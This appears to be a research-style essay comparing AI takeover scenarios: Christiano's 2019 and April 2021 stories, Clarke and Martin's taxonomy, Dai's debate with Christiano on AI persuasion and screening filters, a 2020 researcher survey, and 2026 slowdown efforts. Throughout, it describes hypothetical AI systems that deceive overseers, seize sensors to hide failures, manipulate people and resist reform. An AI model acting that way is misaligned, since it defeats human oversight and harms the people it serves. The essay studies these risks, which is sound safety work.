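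Rohin Shah thought that fixing either alignment or coordination would make the story much less plausible. He believed that for most people choosing which to work on, their own interest mattered more than any difference in value between the two, but his best guess was that technical researchers could do somewhat more good by working on alignment. Christiano's list of ways to avoid the catastrophe includes both kinds of solution. People could learn to build aligned systems, foresee the outcome and make deals to prevent it, put more far-sighted people in charge of institutions, or create a competent enough world government.

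Shah seems right about the story, but the two fixes require different things of people. If researchers find a way to build aligned machines that are just as useful, countries can keep competing without causing this particular catastrophe. If countries instead agree to halt, they have to keep the agreement until someone finds such a method, possibly through changes of government and falling computer prices.

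### How fast AI was improving in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of pretraining loss for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts it, here on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

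But this may partly reflect delayed progress. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The loss therefore understates how fast the models were improving before 2026 and exaggerates the change that followed.

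METR noted on December 5 that broader measures of ability show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Progress on one of these measures, the index ECI, had sped up earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on this index in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but if AI were already speeding up its own development in a strong feedback loop, we would expect repeated speedups.

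Progress is still fast, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. This fits the story, in which people gradually become unable to judge what machines do. If 2026 counts as "kind of weird", the three-year version would end in 2029 and the thirty-year version in 2056. The 2026 measurements can't show which version is closer to the truth, because they test software, and the pace of the story also depends on factories, robots and armies.

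### Attempts to slow down in 2026

AI leaders' reasons for not stopping are much like those in the story. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the technology has great benefits. He also believed it was possible to build AI safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he wanted companies to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period.

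Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

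This counts against the idea that nobody will give up any competitive advantage before a disaster. However, the delay may have had little effect, because research continued during it. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group also modeled waiting periods, during which a company is not allowed to use a new model to help build better ones.

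| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same milestones |

Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect of the pretraining delay. The waiting-period estimates are very uncertain. In a three-year story, two or three days would hardly matter, but five months would be about a seventh of the time. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, while Amodei proposed the longer one as a possible law.

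Lifland wanted to go much further. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China proved determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. In the two-country example, a country never gains by halting alone because its rival always keeps racing. Lifland saw a halt as an opening offer that might change what the rival did.

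Companies have also discussed shared limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company agree not to cross certain levels of pretraining loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on common measures. But he noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss would therefore be another proxy, and a company could stay within it while making its models much more capable.

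These proposals make the companies look more willing to coordinate than readers of the story might expect. Governments have done less. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Around the same time, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Trump nevertheless rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). A hotline could help if something goes visibly wrong, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing down.

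Some American legislators want a much stronger response. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The proposal is some evidence against the story, in which people strongly prefer rules that keep America competitive. But it has not become law, and without a similar commitment from China, its supporters would have to persuade the United States to halt alone.

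## What the 2021 stories add, and whether another failure would come first

Before the April 2021 story, Christiano had already written in *What failure looks like* that a state that slowed AI down on its own would fall behind. Part one of that essay also describes a gap between what people measure and what they want, repairs that work for a while, and a public that is getting richer. The April 2021 story repeats all of this, but it is more specific and ends differently.

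| | Part one of the 2019 essay | April 2021 story |
|---|---|---|
| What the machines optimize | Many separate proxies, such as profit and reported crime | How good results look to people in hindsight, with help from sensors and other AI systems |
| How people respond to failures | They improve the proxies and forbid some tactics | They penalize frauds found later, correct audits, add sensors and assign blame for drone attacks |
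| Warning shots | Abuses that people notice, but no particular accident | A Ponzi scheme, a false earnings report and a war game in which drones give up a city |
| Length | Not given | About three years, though Christiano's own guess was 3 to 30 |
| Point of no return | Perhaps no clear point | Hard to see at the time, but no later than the seizure of the sensors |
| Fate of humans | They lose any real influence over the future | They are dead or totally disempowered |

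The first new element is judgment in hindsight. In the April 2021 story, people everywhere wait for results before judging them, and they still lose control. This answers the natural reply to part one of the 2019 essay, which is to wait and see. For example, if an account balance can mislead, an investor can pay the advisor only after withdrawing the money. The 2019 essay has only a hint of judgment in hindsight, in a remark that machines in charge of repairs would still pursue something easy to measure, "potentially over longer timescales".

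The second is the attack on the sensors. In the 2019 essay, police hide their own failures, and legislation gradually undermines people's ability to perceive problems while giving them increasingly convincing accounts of where the world is going. Each institution distorts its own part of the picture, whereas in the April 2021 story machines seize the whole record at once, by force.

The 2021 stories add an ending that part one lacked, in which machines that pursue only good ratings end human control abruptly and permanently. But that ending requires far more capable and far-sighted machines than a police force that suppresses complaints would.

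The three-year timescale is also new, though it is a choice rather than a finding. On timing, Christiano wrote in 2019 only that a fast enough takeoff would produce the same basic problems inside an AI lab instead of across the world. Three years is long enough for machines to rebuild the economy, and for people to make repairs and then fall behind.

### Seven scenarios and three variables

In September 2021 Sammy Martin and Clarke, who had written the 2020 commentary on the essay, compared seven accounts of AI takeover. They defined takeover as AI systems whose goals are undesirable by human standards making the most consequential decisions about the future. Three variables distinguished most of the accounts: whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what kind of misalignment is involved.

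| Scenario | Speed | Systems | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single superintelligence, or "brain in a box" | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy, in which several systems become superintelligent within months | Fast | Many | Outer |
| 2019 essay, part one | Slow | Many | Outer |
| April 2021 story | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production web | Slow | Many | Outer |
| 2019 essay, part two | Slow | Many | Inner |
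| One project gradually pulls ahead of all others | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

Part one and the April 2021 story have the same entry in every column. To tell them apart, Clarke and Martin treated outer misalignment as a matter of degree. Training objectives range from those that reward almost exactly what people want to those that reward something worthless, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

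They pictured the objective as a "sensory window" onto the world, made up of human feedback and measurements such as GDP, unemployment and approval ratings. Training favors systems that make the view through this window look good.

Clarke and Martin thought the window was large, rich and well defined in part one, but smaller and less well defined in the April 2021 story. Critch's production web, where machines simply maximize output, has an even cruder objective. Clarke and Martin saw three consequences for the April 2021 story.

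1. Survivors are less likely. In part one they gave perhaps even odds that the machines would leave some people alone, because killing everyone would show up in such a rich window. A poorer window is easier to fool.
2. The point of no return comes earlier, because machines need less ability to take control without the window showing it.
3. Warning shots are more likely or more severe, because training fails to penalize more kinds of accident. This assumes that companies deploy the machines before they are clever enough to foresee that an accident would get them shut down.

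### Whether the window is really smaller

The April 2021 story is an odd example of people who can observe little, since they have satellites, recorded email, audits of the auditors, and a hundred cameras on any spot where someone might tamper with one. By comparison, part one has profits, complaints and reported crime. Clarke and Martin list "reduce reported crimes" among part one's training objectives, and a police force can meet that objective by not recording crimes.

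They also assumed that all seven accounts involve highly capable systems that pursue large goals over long periods. If the systems in part one are like this and have cruder measurements to satisfy, they should seize those measurements sooner than the systems in the April 2021 story. That makes it hard to explain part one's gentler ending by its window.

A better explanation is that the machines in the April 2021 story pursue their goals more aggressively. Christiano modeled them on the unaligned benchmark, which will consider attacking the cameras if the attack can succeed. In part one, he described millions of systems that get better at simple goals through trial and error. They manipulate people and resist reform, but he never described them planning to capture every record in the world.

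How long a larger window delays a takeover depends on how fast the machines improve. Suppose a window with ten times as many independent sensors takes ten times as much ability to seize. If the machines' ability doubles every six months, the larger window delays the takeover by about 20 months. If it doubles every five years, the delay is about 17 years. In a three-year story, then, even a large improvement in the sensors delays the takeover only a little.

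Better monitoring can also make the eventual failure more violent. Police who are judged only on complaints can frighten people into silence and leave them alive. If there are also cameras, satellites and auditors, the fear will show up somewhere, so partial deception no longer works. Clarke and Martin may therefore be right that survivors are less likely in the April 2021 story, but for nearly the opposite reason.

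Their second consequence is doubtful. More sensors should raise the ability machines need to take over, so only faster progress could bring an earlier point of no return. The comparison with part one is also weak, because people there hand over control gradually and the machines never need to carry out a takeover.

The third fits the beginning of the story well. At first the financial advisor's window shows little more than an account balance, so a Ponzi scheme looks like a very good investment through it. People then widen the window by adding sensors and penalties, and the accidents stop. Near the end there are more sensors than ever, but machines built most of them.

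Clarke and Martin could fairly say that they meant this last stage by a poorly defined window, but that describes the window after the machines have changed it. Classifying each story by one fixed window leaves out this change, which is the main thing that happens to oversight in the April 2021 story.

### Decisions, pressure and the power to take over

In a second article that month, Martin asked what each account assumes about society. A story about a sudden superintelligence needs few such assumptions, because nobody has time to respond, while a slow story needs more. He gave roughly these answers for four of the accounts.

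| Scenario | Crucial decisions | Competitive pressure | Ability needed for takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single superintelligence | Someone develops it and perhaps releases it | Possibly a race beforehand, but little role after release | Enough to overcome the world from almost nothing |
| 2019 essay, part one | People automate on a large scale and respond inadequately to warning signs | Incentives to keep deploying, with some pressure to fix small errors | None, because control passes without a takeover |
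| April 2021 story | The same, but small disasters also fail to change course | Incentives to keep deploying, with significant pressure to fix small errors | Enough to win from a strong position inside the economy |
| 2019 essay, part two | The same, despite a series of worsening disasters | Strong incentives to keep deploying | Enough to win after some shock has weakened society |

Martin thought an account was less plausible if it required many decisions to all go wrong. By that test, the April 2021 story is less plausible than part one. People in it see one fraud after another, but they respond each time with a fix and never reconsider the whole approach.

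The two articles disagree about competitive pressure. In the first, Clarke and Martin said pressure probably had to be somewhat stronger, or progress somewhat faster, in the April 2021 story than in part one, because people ignore more warnings. In the second, Martin said pressure was weaker, because people cooperate so much on repairs. Both can be right if pressure affects two separate choices. People in the story will pay for better sensors, which cost little, but they won't stop building AI, because stopping could lose them a war.

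Martin also considered how much of an advantage a takeover requires. History suggests that a would-be world conqueror doesn't need a large share of the world's wealth, armies or computers, though one view is that they do because everyone else would oppose them. In 1920 Hitler controlled a tiny share of the world's resources, and twenty years later he controlled a significant one. The closest case to world conquest that Martin gave was Cyrus the Great, who he said ruled just under half of humanity, though ancient population figures are very rough. Martin thought someone who could control 45 percent of humanity might not need vastly greater ability to control all of it.

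These precedents support the April 2021 story in one respect, since its machines start with factories, drones and money that no conqueror had at the outset. But they don't support the hardest part of the story, which is keeping the conquest out of every record. Hitler and Cyrus had no need to do that, and we can't estimate from history what abilities a conqueror would have needed to do it.

### Persuasion before the sensors

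If a takeover that leaves no trace is so demanding, something easier may go wrong first. Dai made this objection soon after Christiano posted the story. He found the ending implausible because Christiano had not explained why a more likely failure would not happen first. Dai suggested that nations, political factions or individuals might use AI-made propaganda to drive people collectively insane.

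Christiano's first answer relied on AI systems that screen messages and on penalties for senders who do harm. Dai then described a harder case, in which an attacker tells an AI to talk with Christiano in the attacker's name, perhaps for years, until Christiano adopts some ideology and spreads it to his friends. Each message looks like ordinary conversation about ethics, and Dai asked how a screening system could tell the sender from a sincere friend.

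Christiano replied that recognizing manipulation should take about as much skill as producing it. If an attacker writes many messages and sends the one most likely to mislead, an equally capable defender can also predict that the message is likely to mislead and warn the reader.

Defense is difficult because the defender sees only the message that arrives. As an invented example, suppose an honest remark is equally likely to move someone toward an ideology or away from it. Seven times out of eight, an attacker who drafts three remarks can send one that pushes toward the ideology. Of 20 remarks chosen this way, about 17 or 18 would push toward it. Honest conversation would produce 17 or more only about once in 800 tries, so the defender has good reason to be suspicious. But if the ideology is true and the evidence favors it, an honest friend's remarks could show the same pattern. Christiano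 granted that a defender might be unable to tell these cases apart when the right answer depends on things other people know.

Dai worried that the screening systems might handle this badly, for example by comparing each message with what an uncorrupted person would be expected to say. Anyone who changed their mind in an unexpected direction would then look like the victim of an attack, and their own AI might advise them to keep quiet. Moral and philosophical progress would depend on what the filters allowed. People could not easily repair the filters together either, since a proposal to change them might itself be an attack. Christiano said he had a different kind of filter in mind, and that he would rather judge a message's effects than whether its sender had been compromised.

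He also said that the AI in his story was still aligned enough to defend people from persuasion. This seems to conflict with his view that every machine in it is misaligned, but both can be true if people complain when they discover that a machine has tricked them, because training then penalizes the machine. Someone who has been thoroughly converted may never complain, so lasting persuasion can escape the penalty, just as a fraud that nobody can ever expose would. It may also be much easier than corrupting every satellite.

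That makes persuasion a serious candidate for an earlier failure. A machine trained on human approval could get better ratings by making people easier to please, and people who saw a forecast of everyone contented would have little reason to object. Rival machines might interfere with one another's persuasion, since two advertisers or two governments want people to believe different things. Christiano's replies give reasons to think a defense is possible in principle, but he also thought civilization might fail to build one.

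### Errors that people lock in

Dai's other worry was that people would make a philosophical mistake permanent. They might write down their present values as a goal for AI systems to pursue, or ask the systems to protect those values from change when neither they nor the systems can tell corruption from moral progress. They might also rely on AI advisers that are extremely convincing but poor at philosophy.

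Christiano hoped to avoid this by separating moral questions from the technological rush. The events in his story take little calendar time, and he wanted people to stay safe and keep enough control to decide the hard questions later. He expected most people to prefer that approach to building an AI that would reach the right conclusions about everything for them. Dai answered that such an AI could leave people in control and only advise them.

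Christiano saw two remaining problems. People might refuse to wait, and instead keep arguing on the internet and tell their AI systems not to protect them from manipulation. Or they might wait, then find that they no longer trusted one another enough to think together. He was more concerned about the first problem.

People could lock in a bad moral theory and still suffer the sensor takeover a year later. If they kept control of the machines, the locked-in mistake would become the main danger, but they would already have avoided the failure in the April 2021 story. So lock-in is mostly a worry about what happens after people solve Christiano's problem, while persuasion could stop them from solving it.

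### Chaos before control

Christiano thought a messier, more visible failure was more likely. His story reminded one reader of the years before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when banks made a lot of money from products that their own analysts admitted they did not fully understand. The comparison supports Christiano's doubts about the tidy ending, because the losses in that crisis became public when borrowers defaulted and banks failed, long before anyone could have made the records look perfect forever.

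Martin's related scenario, which he called "compounding disasters", assumes very strong competitive pressure and very poor decisions. An AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies, and public trust collapses. Autonomous weapons go rogue and attack cities before anyone can stop them. Each disaster leaves society less able to deal with the next, until AI systems take over an already badly damaged civilization. These systems can be less capable than the machines in the April 2021 story, because their opponents are weaker and they don't need to make the world look fine.

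This changes the value of warning shots. Martin usually counted small disasters as helpful because they alert people to the danger, but he acknowledged that they could also destroy the infrastructure and trust people need to agree on a response. A fraud that costs investors some money is probably more useful as a warning than it is harmful. An attack on a city could do more harm than good, even if everyone understands afterward what went wrong.

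Chaos may leave more chances to recover than the April 2021 ending does, because people know that something is wrong and a collapsing economy stops making the chips and repairing the power plants that the machines need. But a frightened government might also give AI more weapons and authority. Neither scenario shows which effect would be stronger.

Martin also described an automated war in which the machines do try to serve their operators. Countries put them in charge of drones and factories, but the machines are bad at predicting one another and at judging their chances of victory. They enter arms races and commit themselves in advance to wars that nobody can call off. People could avoid the April 2021 catastrophe by building machines with the right motives and still suffer this one.

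A commenter thought the exercise had paid too much attention to disasters. He argued that companies such as Standard Oil and IBM had once seemed likely to own everything, but competition and innovation had usually prevented it. Martin replied that power-seeking by machines was a specific reason to expect a worse outcome this time. But he agreed that people might control many AI systems by denying resources to those that misbehave, and that this could keep working. In that case, the repairs in the April 2021 story would succeed.

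### What researchers expected in 2020

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance which catastrophes they thought most likely, and 75 replied. Their summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, appeared in June 2021. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then gave probabilities for five scenarios and for some other scenario being the cause.

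On average, respondents gave 18 percent to part one of the 2019 essay, 16 percent to part two and 16 percent to a single superintelligence. The other two named scenarios were deliberate misuse and a war made worse by AI. "Other scenarios" received 25 percent, more than any named one. Most of the alternatives they described had no public write-up, though a few were variations on the three takeover scenarios.

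Respondents disagreed more than the averages show. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more, while 64 percent of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10 percent each. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die). Part one's lead of two percentage points therefore means very little.

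These figures also don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which drew on the full, then unpublished paper, reported that the median respondent put the chance of one at about 10 percent, with individual answers from 0.1 to 100 percent. Multiplying 10 percent by 18 percent gives a chance of about 2 percent for part one, but this is only a rough guide because it mixes a median with an average. Christiano told Filan in December 2021 that he expected misalignment to reduce human potential by 10 to 20 percent on average, counting the cases where people avoid it.

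The survey did not ask about the April 2021 story because respondents answered eight months before Christiano posted it. The survey's categories don't fit the story well either. It described part one as AI systems pursuing easily measured goals until people permanently lose "some influence" over the future, and part two as systems that seek influence until people die out or lose all of it. The April 2021 story combines the cause in part one with the outcome in part two, so neither figure is an estimate of its probability.

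Readers may also have understood part one more broadly than its wording suggests. Astral Codex Ten illustrated it with a robot policeman that makes crimes hard to report, then deceives everyone so that they won't close the loophole. That robot resembles the machines in the April 2021 story. If some respondents pictured something similar, part of the 18 percent should count toward the later story, but the published answers don't show how much.

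The respondents worked in a field that people mostly enter because they are worried about AI. One respondent was unsure whether to count a disaster that a safe AI could have prevented if someone had built it in time. The researchers had meant to include such cases and admitted that the instructions were unclear. The answers are also six years old and record what specialists expected before any of them had seen AI agents do long, unsupervised work.
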